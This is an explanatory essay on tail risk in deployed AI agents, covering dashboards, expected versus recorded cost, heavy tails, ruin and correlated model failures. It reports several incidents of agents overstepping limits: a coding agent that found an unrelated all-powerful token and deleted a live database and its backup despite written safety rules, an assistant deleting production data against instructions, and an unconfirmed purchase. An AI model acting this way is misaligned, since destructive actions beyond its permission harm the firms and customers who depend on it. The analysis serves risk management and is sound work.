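# Tail risk in AI deployments: why average cost is not enough and what an operations dashboard should show

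## What an AI operations dashboard reports and the terms needed to read it

Tail risk is the chance of a rare and very large loss. The name comes from a graph of losses by size, where the few enormous ones lie far out along a thin end, the tail. Insurers and banks have long measured this risk because one fire or fraud can cost more than years of small claims. Organisations that run AI systems face it too. A system may handle thousands of routine jobs for a few cents each, then pay the wrong person or delete a company's records on one of them. The people in charge of the system monitor it mainly through an operations dashboard, so whether they notice the risk depends a good deal on which figures the dashboard contains.

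### The dashboard and its readers

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a guide for the engineers who keep the company's services running, defines a dashboard as an application, usually web-based, that summarizes a service's core metrics. The builder chooses these metrics in advance, and readers can filter them, for example by date or product, but can't see anything the builder left out. Most dashboards are used alongside alerts, which monitoring software sends to a person by ticket, email or pager when a metric crosses a set threshold. Google's own teams avoid requiring anyone to watch a screen for problems. People rely on alerts for urgent problems and use the dashboard to review metrics and make decisions.

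Operators, the engineers and support managers who run an AI system day to day, look for faults they can fix soon, such as a slow model provider, a burst of errors or spending above budget. Executives review the system over weeks or months to decide whether to give it more work. A board of directors may see a single page each quarter and has to judge whether the organisation could bear what might go wrong.

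People who read the dashboard decide whether to expand, restrict or stop a deployment. Expanding can mean serving more customers, handling larger sums or allowing new kinds of action. Restricting can mean capping payments or requiring a person to approve each one. A figure that is useful for one decision may be useless for another. For example, response time helps an operator find a fault, but it gives a board no reason to double the refund limit.

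Who should read a dashboard can be unclear. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, Aquino (2026) reports an example from James Cook of IBM: a human-resources system that explains the parental-leave policy, calculates what an employee is eligible for, suggests a plan and files the request. If the system applies the policy wrongly, human resources, IT, compliance or whoever owns the leave process could be responsible, and Cook argues that the organisation needs to be clear which. At least one reader of that system's dashboard needs the authority to restrict the system.

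### The usual figures

Commercial dashboards for AI systems mainly report volume, success rate, response time and cost. Grafana Labs' *GenAI Agent Observability*, the documentation for one such product, lists panels for the number of runs, total spending in dollars, spending per agent, requests per second, average duration, and the duration that 95% of operations do not exceed. OpsRamp's *Agent Observability* describes an "Executive Summary" with total requests, calls to the language model, success rate and tokens, the small units of text by which model providers usually charge. Operators can set alerts on such figures, and Grafana Labs suggests alerts for the error rate, slow responses, daily cost above budget and a falling quality score.

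Success rate needs the most care because it depends on who or what decides that a task succeeded. Google counts a request as an error if it fails openly or if it returns a success code with the wrong content, and warns that only end-to-end tests can detect the second kind. Similarly, if an AI system refunds the wrong customer and marks the task complete, the task counts as a success until somebody checks.

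Cost per task has a similar weakness, since it ignores whether the run succeeded. In *The KPIs that actually matter for production AI agents*, Fateh and Liu (2026) therefore recommend cost per successful task. A system that costs $0.10 a run and fails half the time costs $0.20 per success. They also measure how often people accept the system's work unchanged, edit it or undo it.

Even cost per success can mislead on its own, so a dashboard should show it next to the success rate. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging deployed language models, compares a system that completes 20% of requests correctly at $0.01 per request with one that completes 90% at $0.10 per request. The weaker system has the lower cost per correct answer, $0.05 against about $0.11. But if each correct answer is worth $1, the weaker system yields $0.19 of net value per request and the stronger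 one yields $0.80.

The cost panels in Grafana Labs' list cover spending on the agents, but no panel in the list covers the later cost of a mistaken action. That gap may matter little for a system that only drafts text.

### Systems that act

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps by operating other software. For example, an agent used in customer service might look up an order, check it against the returns policy and issue a refund. An agent takes actions like these itself, whereas a plain chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it.

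Abbas and colleagues describe an assistant that receives three requests: to rewrite a meeting note, to find a supplier's current returns policy, and to decide whether to carry out an action on a customer's account. All three are language processing tasks and may cost about the same to run. A mistake in the note means someone has to rewrite a sentence, while a mistake with the account may mean the assistant does something nobody authorised. The possible loss depends on what the agent has permission to reach, such as a payment system or a customer database, and is not limited by what the task costs to run.

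On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backup of PocketOS, a small company whose software serves car-rental firms. Aquino reports that the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, had given the agent a routine job in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. When the agent hit a mismatch in its login credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token allowed every operation at the company's hosting provider, including deletion. The volume had the same name in staging and in production, the live system customers relied on, and deleting it required no confirmation. The incident took nine seconds and happened even though Crane had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration.

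Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite other cases in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. In one, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database against instructions. In another, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They conclude that agents can do harm beyond failing at the task, because agents modify data and trigger irreversible effects.

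### Operating cost and loss

Accounts of an AI system need to keep two kinds of money apart. Operating cost is the routine cost of running it: model use, infrastructure, retries and human review. Loss is the cost that a failure causes. Abbas and colleagues put both into one formula for the expected cost of a request:

expected cost = model use + retries + human review + (p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …)

Each p is the probability of one kind of failure, such as a wrong refund or a breach of contract, and each L is the damage when it happens. The organisation pays the first three items steadily, through invoices and wages. It pays the items in brackets only when something fails, and the expense may be charged to the legal or customer services department instead of the AI team.

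Some items are hard to classify as either losses or ordinary costs. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, part of the international rules on bank capital, makes this distinction in detail. It counts as loss the direct charges from an event, including settlements, along with related legal fees and the cost of repair or replacement that restores the earlier position. It excludes general maintenance, insurance premiums and improvements the bank makes afterwards. If the same rule is applied to AI, the cost of rebuilding a deleted database is a loss, while the cost of tightening permissions the following week is an ordinary investment. Similarly, the time a clerk spends checking refunds before they go out is an operating cost, but time spent chasing a mistaken refund is part of a loss.

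Direct payments, such as a mistaken refund, an unauthorised purchase or a fine, are the easiest losses to see. Recovery work is less visible because much of it is staff time. At PocketOS, Crane was still working to restore service thirty hours after the deletion.

Business interruption is the income an organisation loses while it cannot operate or deliver. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season of television, and the show could not air. Lost income is easy to leave out of a loss record. The Basel Committee's list of items covers charges, costs and provisions but has no line for sales that never happened, so an organisation that uses the list should add one.

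A company can be legally liable even when its AI system only produces text. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount retroactively, under a policy that did not exist. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission", according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The law is less settled for agents. Who must pay when an agent harms consumers is still an open question, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), and a company can hardly put a firm figure on that liability in advance.

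The remaining kind of loss falls on people outside the firm. For example, the rental companies that were PocketOS's customers lost their reservation records. In a summary of Singapore's governance framework for agents, the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia lists unfair hiring decisions and the exposure of personal data among the risks. Abbas and colleagues point out that if L records only what the operator pays, it leaves out such harm, and a deployment can look efficient because the people it hurts have no claim. They would count damage to everyone affected. When nobody can justify a dollar figure for a harm, as with a severe clinical error, they rank it by severity and cap its probability.

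That wider view also changes how to count direct payments. A mistaken refund moves money from one party to another, so Abbas and colleagues count only the net damage. The firm's own books show the full amount as lost until someone recovers it. Either treatment works if the dashboard states whose loss it counts.

### Frequency, severity and the tail

Insurers have the most settled vocabulary for losses. In their actuarial textbook, Werner and Modlin define an exposure as the basic unit of risk, such as one house insured for one year. Frequency is the number of claims divided by the number of exposures, and severity is the average cost of a claim. With 100,000 claims on 2,000,000 exposures, frequency is 5%. If those claims cost $300 million in total, severity is $3,000. Multiplying frequency by severity gives an average loss of $150 per exposure.

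The same terms apply to an AI agent. Suppose an agent handles twenty refund requests, and each costs $0.50 to run.

| Tasks | Operating cost of each | Loss on each | Total cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks with no failure | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 |
| 1 refund slightly too large | $0.50 | $6 | $6.50 |
| 1 refund issued twice | $0.50 | $24 | $24.50 |
| 1 large refund to the wrong account | $0.50 | $570 | $570.50 |

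Operating cost comes to $10 and losses to $600. The average cost is the total recorded cost divided by the number of tasks, which is $0.50 if the record excludes losses and $30.50 if it includes them. Anyone who quotes an average cost should say whether it includes losses.

Exposure here is twenty tasks, so the frequency of failure is three in twenty, or 15%. The average severity is $200, although the three failures cost $6, $24 and $570. Frequency times severity gives $30, the average loss per task. The frequency depends on how exposure is counted. If the agent paid refunds on only eight of the twenty requests, and the operator counts refunds paid instead of tasks, the same three failures give a frequency of 37.5%. Werner and Modlin advise documenting which claims and exposures went into a ratio, and the advice applies to any failure rate on a dashboard. Rabanser and colleagues also separate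 frequency from severity when they test agents, measuring how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad its violations are.

The 95th percentile, or p95, is the smallest value that at least 95% of cases do not exceed. When the twenty total costs are sorted from smallest to largest, p95 is the nineteenth, $24.50. The 99th percentile, or p99, is the largest cost, $570.50, because the other nineteen tasks make up only 95% of the total. Percentiles can describe any quantity, but p95 on an operations dashboard usually refers to response time, not cost or loss.

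The tail is the rare, most costly end of the distribution. It has no natural starting point, so people choose one, often the worst 5% or 1% of cases. In the example, the worst 5% is a single task, the refund to the wrong account. In a longer record, the tail would hold many cases. Expected shortfall would summarize them in one number, their average loss.

A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few extreme values can make up much of the total. The largest of a thousand losses from such a distribution may exceed all the others combined, whereas the tallest of a thousand adults adds almost nothing to their combined height. The example illustrates a heavy tail, since one failure accounts for $570 of the $600 lost, or 95%. But twenty tasks are too few to establish that the agent's losses are heavy-tailed, because the term describes the whole range of losses the agent could produce, and another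 twenty tasks might include no large failure.

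## How an average cost hides rare severe failures

An average cost can describe the past correctly and still be a poor guide to what a system costs to run. The twenty refund requests in the previous section included one large failure, so their average reflected it. A deployed system may run for a year or more before its first large failure, and until then its average cost includes none. The example of a hypothetical support agent shows how large the gap between the past average and the actual running cost can be.

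### A support agent with three kinds of failure

The agent answers customers, issues refunds and edits accounts. It handles 200,000 tasks a month, and each task costs $0.40 to run. A minor failure might be refunding slightly too much, a moderate one losing a business customer's order, and a severe one deleting a client's records. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that failures are independent and that all failures of the same kind cost the same.

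| Item | Chance per task | Cost each time | Expected number a month | Expected cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | Every task | $0.40 | 200,000 | $0.40 |
| Minor failure | 1 in 100 | $20 | 2,000 | $0.20 |
| Moderate failure | 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 | 20 | $0.20 |
| Severe failure | 1 in 2,000,000 | $1.5 million | 0.1 | $0.75 |
| Total | | | | $1.55 |

The true expected cost, which the average would approach over a very long run, is $1.55 a task. Severe failures make up almost half of it, although the agent causes one only about every ten months.

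Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution, so if a period averages m events, the chance that it has none is e^(−m). Severe failures average 0.1 a month, or 1.2 a year, so about 90% of months and about 30% of years have none.

In a month without a severe failure, the company spends $80,000 on running the agent, $40,000 on minor failures and $40,000 on moderate ones, for a total of $160,000, or $0.80 a task. One severe failure raises the month's total to $1.66 million, or $8.30 a task. The monthly average is therefore either about $0.80 or at least $8.30, and never close to $1.55. If the company leaves losses out of the average, the dashboard shows $0.40 every month, even when a severe failure occurs.

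The gap can reverse a business decision. Suppose the company receives $1.20 in revenue per task. It loses an average of $0.35 per task, or $840,000 a year, but in a quiet month it appears to make $0.40 per task, which gives a manager good reason to assign the agent more work.

### Why the recorded average is usually too low

The average of the recorded costs, which statisticians call the sample mean, is unbiased, meaning that its errors would cancel out over a great many years. But it often underestimates the true average and occasionally overestimates it by a large amount. In a year with no severe failure, the support agent's recorded average is about $0.80 a task. It rises to $1.43 with one failure and $2.05 with two. About two years in three have at most one severe failure, and the recorded average in those years is below the true average of $1.55.

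The usual measure of a sample mean's precision is its standard error, σ/√n, where n is the number of tasks and σ is the standard deviation, which describes how widely costs vary between tasks. Here σ is about $1,060, nearly all of it due to severe failures. The standard error is $2.37 for a month of tasks and $0.68 for a year. To reduce it to 10% of the true average cost, the company would need about 47 million tasks, which would take almost twenty years, and the agent would have to stay the same throughout.

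An analyst with data from only quiet months would not know this, because they would estimate σ at about $20 from the recorded costs. That gives a standard error of 4.5 cents, so the analyst would report with 95% confidence that the average cost lies between $0.71 and $0.89. The bootstrap, a common way to measure uncertainty by drawing repeated samples from the data, fails for the same reason, because it cannot draw a severe failure that the data do not contain. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) concludes that standard bootstrap methods do not give valid results for heavy-tailed problems when the sample size is moderate.

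A better formula cannot fully solve the problem. In *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) prove a limit that applies to every possible method. Their proof uses two distributions in which almost every observation is zero. With a small probability p, an observation equals a large number c in the first distribution and −c in the second, so the true means are pc and −pc. But a sample of n observations is all zeros with probability (1 − p)^n, and then no method can determine which distribution produced it. The same problem applies to the support agent. An otherwise identical agent that never failed severely would have a true cost of $0.80, but in 90% of months nobody could distinguish the two by their costs.

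The alternatives to the sample mean that Lugosi and Mendelson recommend can do harm here. Their main example, the median of means, splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. For a year of the agent's tasks, their theorem requires 24 blocks and guarantees, with 95% confidence, an estimate within about $6.70 of the true cost, which is useless when the true cost is $1.55. Each block covers about half a month, and very few blocks contain a severe failure, so the median of means would be near $0.80 in almost every year, even one with three severe failures. Taleb (2020) warns more generally in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that a measure that hardly moves after an extreme event may be steady because it carries no information about extremes.

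Averages are also harder to estimate in many real cases than in this example, where all severe failures cost the same. When their costs vary widely, the average takes even longer to stabilize. Taleb uses the distribution in which 20% of people own 80% of the land. If losses follow this distribution, about 92% of them are smaller than the true mean. The average then needs about a hundred billion observations to become as stable as an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution (a bell curve).

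A manager might try to account for this by adding a safety margin to the recorded average. A 20% margin would raise $0.80 to $0.96, but the support agent's costs require a 94% margin, and the manager couldn't work out that figure from a record with no severe failures. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) examines the equivalent correction for returns, lowering the sample mean, and finds it inadequate when tails are heavy.

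### Equal averages and the chance of ruin

Even a company that knew its true average cost would not know whether it could survive a bad year. Actuaries study that question in ruin theory. In the standard model, a company starts with a reserve, takes in premiums at a steady rate and pays claims that arrive at random. Ruin occurs when the reserve first falls below zero. *Exact solution of the ruin problem with proportional investments* (Promyslov, Romanov and Yurieva, 2026) extends the model to insurers that invest part of their money.

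Suppose the company behind the support agent pays its routine costs from revenue and keeps $4 million for severe failures. Each severe failure costs $1.5 million, so the reserve can cover two in a year but not three. The chance of three or more in a year is about 12%. If the company refills the reserve every January, the chance that it runs out at least once in the next five years is about 47%.

Other agents could have the same average cost but a very different chance of ruin. Each agent in the table below has the same operating cost and the same minor and moderate failures as before. Only the severe failures differ, and in every row they add an average of $0.75 a task, so the true cost is always $1.55.

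| Chance of a severe failure | Cost of each | Expected number a year | Years with none | Years that exceed $4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | $15,000 | 120 | Practically none | Practically none |
| 1 in 2,000,000 | $1.5 million | 1.2 | 30% | 12% |
| 1 in 20,000,000 | $15 million | 0.12 | 89% | 11% |

If each failure cost $15,000, the company would see about ten a month. Its recorded average would stay fairly close to $1.55, and exhausting the reserve would take 267 failures in a year. If each failure cost $15 million, the dashboard would look excellent in about nine years out of ten, but a single failure would cost almost four times the reserve.

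A larger reserve reduces the danger but ties up money that the company could use elsewhere. For the original agent, a $6 million reserve would cover four severe failures and bring the chance of ruin below 1%. That is more than three times the $1.8 million that severe failures cost in an average year. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) likewise write that insurers must hold much more capital when losses become more variable, even if the expected loss stays the same. An average cost per task doesn't include the expense of holding this reserve.

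Growth does not always help either. Insurers normally rely on size, because many small policies make total claims predictable. Trout and colleagues point out that this breaks down if one loss can exceed everything else the insurer covers, because each new policy then adds more catastrophic risk than its premium pays for. In a model of insurers exposed to a single enormous claim, *Sharp large deviation estimates for heavy-tailed extrema* (2025) finds a case where the probability of ruin never shrinks to zero, however many policies the insurer sells. With heavy tails, ruin typically comes from one large claim instead of a run of moderate ones, which *Finite-time ruin probabilities under large-claim reinsurance treaties for heavy-tailed claim sizes* (2019) calls the "principle of one big jump". In the support agent example, it takes three severe failures to exhaust the reserve only because the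 cost of each is fixed at $1.5 million.

### Copies of one model can fail together

So far, this section has assumed that severe failures happen independently. That assumption is less reasonable for AI agents than for house fires in different cities. Copies of an agent usually run the same model with the same instructions, so an input that makes one copy fail may make them all fail. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a single malicious prompt or unfamiliar situation can trigger failures in every agent at once, and their agreement can make the wrong answer look reliable.

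Suppose the support agent's severe failures come only in threes, perhaps because each faulty update harms three large clients on the same day. If this happens 0.4 times a year on average, the agent still causes an average of 1.2 severe failures a year, and its true cost is still $1.55 a task. But the correlation between failures raises the share of years with no severe failure from 30% to 67%, so the dashboard looks better in most years. It also raises the chance of exhausting the $4 million reserve from 12% to 33%.

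Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why scale does not remove this risk. Suppose many deployments use one model, and in any period there is a probability q that a shared fault strikes them all. Let a be the expected loss per deployment without the fault and b the expected loss with it. As the number of deployments grows, the variance of their average loss (the square of its standard deviation) approaches:

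q × (1 − q) × (b − a)²

The formula does not include the number of deployments. If q is 1%, a is $1,000 and b is $100,000, the standard deviation of the average loss stays near $9,850 whether there are ten thousand deployments or ten million. If the losses were fully independent, the standard deviation would shrink towards zero as the number of deployments grew.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar result for expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. In their model, expected shortfall stays above a certain floor however many agents share the same AI model. Both are Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names. Their numbers are illustrative, so the paper gives a reason to expect a floor but doesn't estimate how high it is.

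A company could try to avoid the problem by using models from several providers, or by having a second model check the first. But its choice is limited, since Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Models from different providers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake. This is a serious weakness in any dashboard whose success rate depends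 on an AI grader.

Two other experiments also found correlations between models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. None of these experiments measured failures in high-stakes actions such as deletions or payments, so it remains uncertain how strongly those failures coincide across providers.

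Variety still gives some protection. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write the same program for authorising missile launches many times, using different models and programming languages. They then ran a million inputs through the 48 versions that had passed an initial test. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Groups of three versions that decided by majority vote failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single version. If failures had been independent at the same rates, a group of three would have averaged less than one. A company that multiplies the failure rates of its agent and its checker will expect far more protection than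 it gets.

### Losses that never enter the average

The $1.55 figure includes the full $1.5 million for each severe failure. Real accounts often include less of the loss because part of it falls on someone else. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for consequential damage, which leaves users with uncompensated losses. Suppose each deletion costs the support agent's operator $1.5 million and costs its clients another $3 million that they never recover. The expected cost to everyone is then $3.05 a task, about twice the operator's figure.

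Bankruptcy can distort the operator's view further. If the operator of the agent with a 1 in 20,000,000 chance of a $15 million failure has only $4 million to lose, the remaining $11 million falls on clients, lenders or insurers. The operator's own expected cost for severe failures then drops from $0.75 to $0.20 a task. By that measure, the agent that does the most damage in a single event looks like the cheapest of the three in the table.

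A harm with no agreed price, such as a leaked medical record, counts as zero in the average cost unless someone assigns it an amount. Choosing that amount is partly a moral judgement, so two companies with identical failures could report different averages.

### The case for averages, and where it holds

Despite these problems, economists have a serious argument for judging a large company by its average cost. A large company may have thousands of shareholders who also own parts of many other businesses. A $1.5 million loss hardly affects any of them, and good luck elsewhere will tend to offset it. They would want the company to be risk-neutral, that is, to treat a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million. On this view, a company that spends extra money to avoid large losses is wasting its shareholders' money. *A Framework for Risk Management*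 (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1994) reports that until the 1970s finance specialists accepted this kind of reasoning and thought companies had no need to manage risk for investors, who could do it themselves.

Averages have practical advantages too. A company can compute one from its invoices and loss records without estimating the tail, and managers can compare it across teams and months. Averages also make changes in routine costs easy to detect. The support agent's average varies by only a few cents between quiet months, so a rise from $0.80 to $0.95 would be a strong sign that something had changed.

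A risk-neutral company should minimise its expected cost, which is $1.55 a task, but its dashboard usually shows a recorded average of $0.80. The two figures can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose an approval step would prevent every severe failure and cost $0.30 a task. It would reduce the expected cost from $1.55 to $1.10, so the company should adopt it. But in most months it would raise the recorded average from $0.80 to $1.10, and a manager with a cost target might remove it.

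Stulz (2024), in *Risk, the Limits of Financial Risk Management, and Corporate Resilience*, gives a similar example for fire sprinklers. Sprinklers cost $5 million and cut fire damage from $1 billion to $100 million. With a 5% chance of fire, they save $45 million on average, for a net gain of $40 million. Even shareholders who are indifferent to risk should want them, and owning shares in other companies would not recover that $40 million. Yet if the company has no fire, its accounts show only the $5 million expense.

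Stulz also argues that risk-neutral shareholders should care about the size of possible losses, because a large loss can cause further damage. A company short of cash may cancel good projects. Customers may avoid its products if they doubt it will honour its warranties, and employees may demand higher pay. A loss of $4.5 million in one year can therefore cost more in total than three losses of $1.5 million spread over a decade.

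Froot and colleagues describe a case where only the spread of outcomes changes. An imaginary drug company has an equal chance of receiving $100 million, $200 million or $300 million in cash, depending on exchange rates. It can't raise outside money for research. Spending $200 million on research creates $90 million of net value, but spending $100 million creates only $60 million. If the company uses financial contracts to guarantee itself $200 million, its average cash flow stays the same, but it avoids losing $30 million of value in one case out of three, which is worth $10 million on average.

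This reasoning does not always favour less risk. Stulz notes that overcautious managers may need to take more risk, and a company that refused every agent that could cause a large loss would give up useful work. How much risk a company should accept depends on its reserves and on what else a loss would damage, which an average cost does not include.

The recorded average works well when losses are small, independent and reversible. If failures are independent and cost the same, the typical error in the recorded loss is about 1/√N of the true figure, where N is the expected number of failures. For the support agent's 2,000 minor failures a month, the error is about 2%. For its 20 moderate failures a month, the error is 22% over one month and 6% over a year. For severe failures, it is 91% even over a year. Small losses also pose little threat to a reserve, and the company has a chance to limit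 the damage from reversible ones. For example, it can usually get back an overpaid refund, whereas a lost database may be unrecoverable if its backup is gone too.

A very large company can extend this range somewhat. If it ran a hundred such agents and their failures were independent, it would see about 120 severe failures a year, and its average cost for the year would usually be within about 14 cents of $1.55 a task. Using one model for all the agents could undo that advantage by making them fail together. If the 120 failures came in bursts of 60, twice a year on average, about one year in seven would have no severe failures and an average cost of $0.80 a task.

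## What agent tests and loss records show about the tail

The support agent in the previous section was designed to have a heavy tail. Whether real agents have one has to be measured, and the evidence varies in quality. Researchers have recorded running costs over tens of thousands of test runs and tested how often agents break rules on smaller sets of tasks. Evidence about actual losses comes mostly from news reports, lawsuits and companies' own disclosures, and nobody knows how many tasks those cases came from.

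### A few runs can use most of the tokens

An agent combines a model with a harness, the software that gives the model instructions, carries out its actions and ends the run. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested many pairings of model and harness on six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), with four attempts at each task. They analysed 52,168 runs and counted the tokens each used, whether or not it succeeded.

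In a symmetric distribution, the mean equals the median (the middle value). Here the mean was higher than the median in 89 of the 90 settings, each of which is one pairing on one benchmark. In the three most skewed settings, the mean was roughly seven to twelve times the median.

In one extreme setting, the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, paired with a harness called Pi, attempted 45 software-repair tasks four times each. Of the 180 runs, the nine (5%) that used the most tokens accounted for about 83% of the total. On average, each used about ninety times as many tokens as each of the other 171 runs. The agent solved a quarter of its attempts, but the failed attempts used almost all the tokens.

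Failures also used more tokens than successes in a stronger system, DeepSeek V4 Pro running in DeepSeek's own harness. It failed just over half its attempts on a benchmark of command-line tasks, and those attempts used more than three-quarters of the tokens. The average failure therefore used over two and a half times as many tokens as the average success.

Low token use can also be a sign of failure. On a benchmark that simulates several days of office work, Kimi K2.7 with the Pi harness used few tokens and ended normally with a gradable result in 99% of attempts. It scored about 12 out of 100, while the same model in another harness scored 70. A dashboard showing only cost and completion rate would have made the lower-scoring agent look better.

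### Why other studies found a smaller spread

Two studies of coding agents found much less variation between repeated runs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran each of eight models four times on each of 500 software-repair tasks. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The largest gaps were thirtyfold.

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five tasks. The runs varied how fully the instructions described the task and how much thinking the model did, with fifteen repeats of each combination. Costs typically varied between repeats by a factor of 1.34 (the geometric standard deviation). If costs are lognormally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of repeats would cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount.

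These two results agree, because under the same assumption, a spread of 1.34 means the largest of four runs uses a little under twice as many tokens as the smallest. But that spread also puts the mean only about 4% above the median, and the largest 5% of runs would use about 9% of the tokens instead of 83%.

Much of the gap probably comes from what the researchers compared. Bai and colleagues' factor of two and Smékal's 1.34 describe repeated runs of the same task. Zhang and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a benchmark, so their figures include differences between easy and hard tasks. Bai and colleagues also found a heavy right tail when they compared different tasks. The task with the highest average token use took about 7 million more tokens than the task with the lowest.

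Failure is another likely reason. Smékal's agent solved four of its five tasks at least 98% of the time, so few runs could have got stuck. Bai and colleagues found that agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files in expensive runs, and that models generally spent more on tasks none of them could solve. They suggest that the models lack a reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop. The factor of two is also an average over 500 tasks, so a few thirtyfold gaps would barely change it. No one has varied these conditions separately, so it is uncertain how much each contributes.

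A company's bill covers a mix of tasks, including failed ones, so the pooled figures are the better guide to it. The expensive tasks are hard to identify in advance. In Bai and colleagues' data, 6.7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Models also underestimated their own token use, and their predictions correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use. A trial run helps more, and Smékal found that one run costing 11 cents cut the typical error in predicting a new task's cost from 161% to 36%.

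This part of the tail is often small in dollars. For the support agent, a run costing a hundred times the usual amount would come to $40. The danger grows when an agent can keep buying expensive services without a limit.

### The accounting agent that spent $50,000

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes such a case at a global financial-services company. The company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and let it read and change internal billing databases. The agent reached a record with a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data) and called a formatting tool to handle it, but the tool failed.

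At that point the agent should have stopped or passed the problem to a person. Instead it entered a loop, trying one correction after another and making more paid requests to other software each time. With no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 requests in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (Mandiant, 2026), a report by Google Cloud's security specialists. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) also covers the case but relies on Mandiant, so it does not confirm it independently.

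The requests cost about $3.30 each on average, which might have looked normal throughout. The warning sign was the rate of more than four requests a second. According to InfoQ (2026), a request appears in Amazon's cloud logs within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later. With that delay, a spending panel would not have shown the spending until long after the loop ended.

The $50,000 cloud bill is a loss because a failure caused it. A company that records the whole bill as model use would show high spending for the month but no loss. The figure covers only the cloud charges, so the full loss, including the disrupted transactions, was presumably larger.

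### How often tested agents break rules

Token counts would not reveal that a cheap run had refunded the wrong customer. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested for this kind of failure by running 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

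Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose. From the results they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated attempts produce similar results, actions and costs.
- Robustness covers how well the agent copes with the deliberate changes.
- Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
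- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

For the safety metrics, a language model read the record of each task and looked for violations. On τ-bench these were unauthorised changes, wrong transaction amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get around a policy. Each violation has a weight of 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1.0 if high, and a task with several violations takes the weight of the worst. The safety score is:

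1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight among those tasks)

The table applies the formula to two hypothetical agents that each handle 1,000 tasks.

| | Low-severity violations | Medium | High | Tasks with a violation | Average weight | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 26 | 0 | 0 | 2.6% | 0.25 | 0.9935 |
| Agent B | 16 | 3 | 1 | 2.0% | 0.325 | 0.9935 |

The two agents get equal scores, although only agent B committed a severe violation. The formula is still an average, and it counts a severe violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, while in the running example a severe failure costs 75,000 times as much.

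Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from their overall reliability score, which averages the other three groups, because an average would obscure violations, which they call "a *tail phenomenon*". Suppose an agent scores 0.80 in each of the other groups but causes catastrophic harm in 1% of tasks. Its safety score is 0.99, so averaging all four groups would give 0.8475, compared with 0.85 for a perfectly safe agent with the same other scores. The researchers treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

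Recent frontier models broke markedly fewer rules than older ones, and the most capable model from each provider followed them best. Most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations across all models were wrong charges and refunds. Other aspects of reliability improved less. Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and their use of tokens and computing varied widely between attempts, especially on GAIA.

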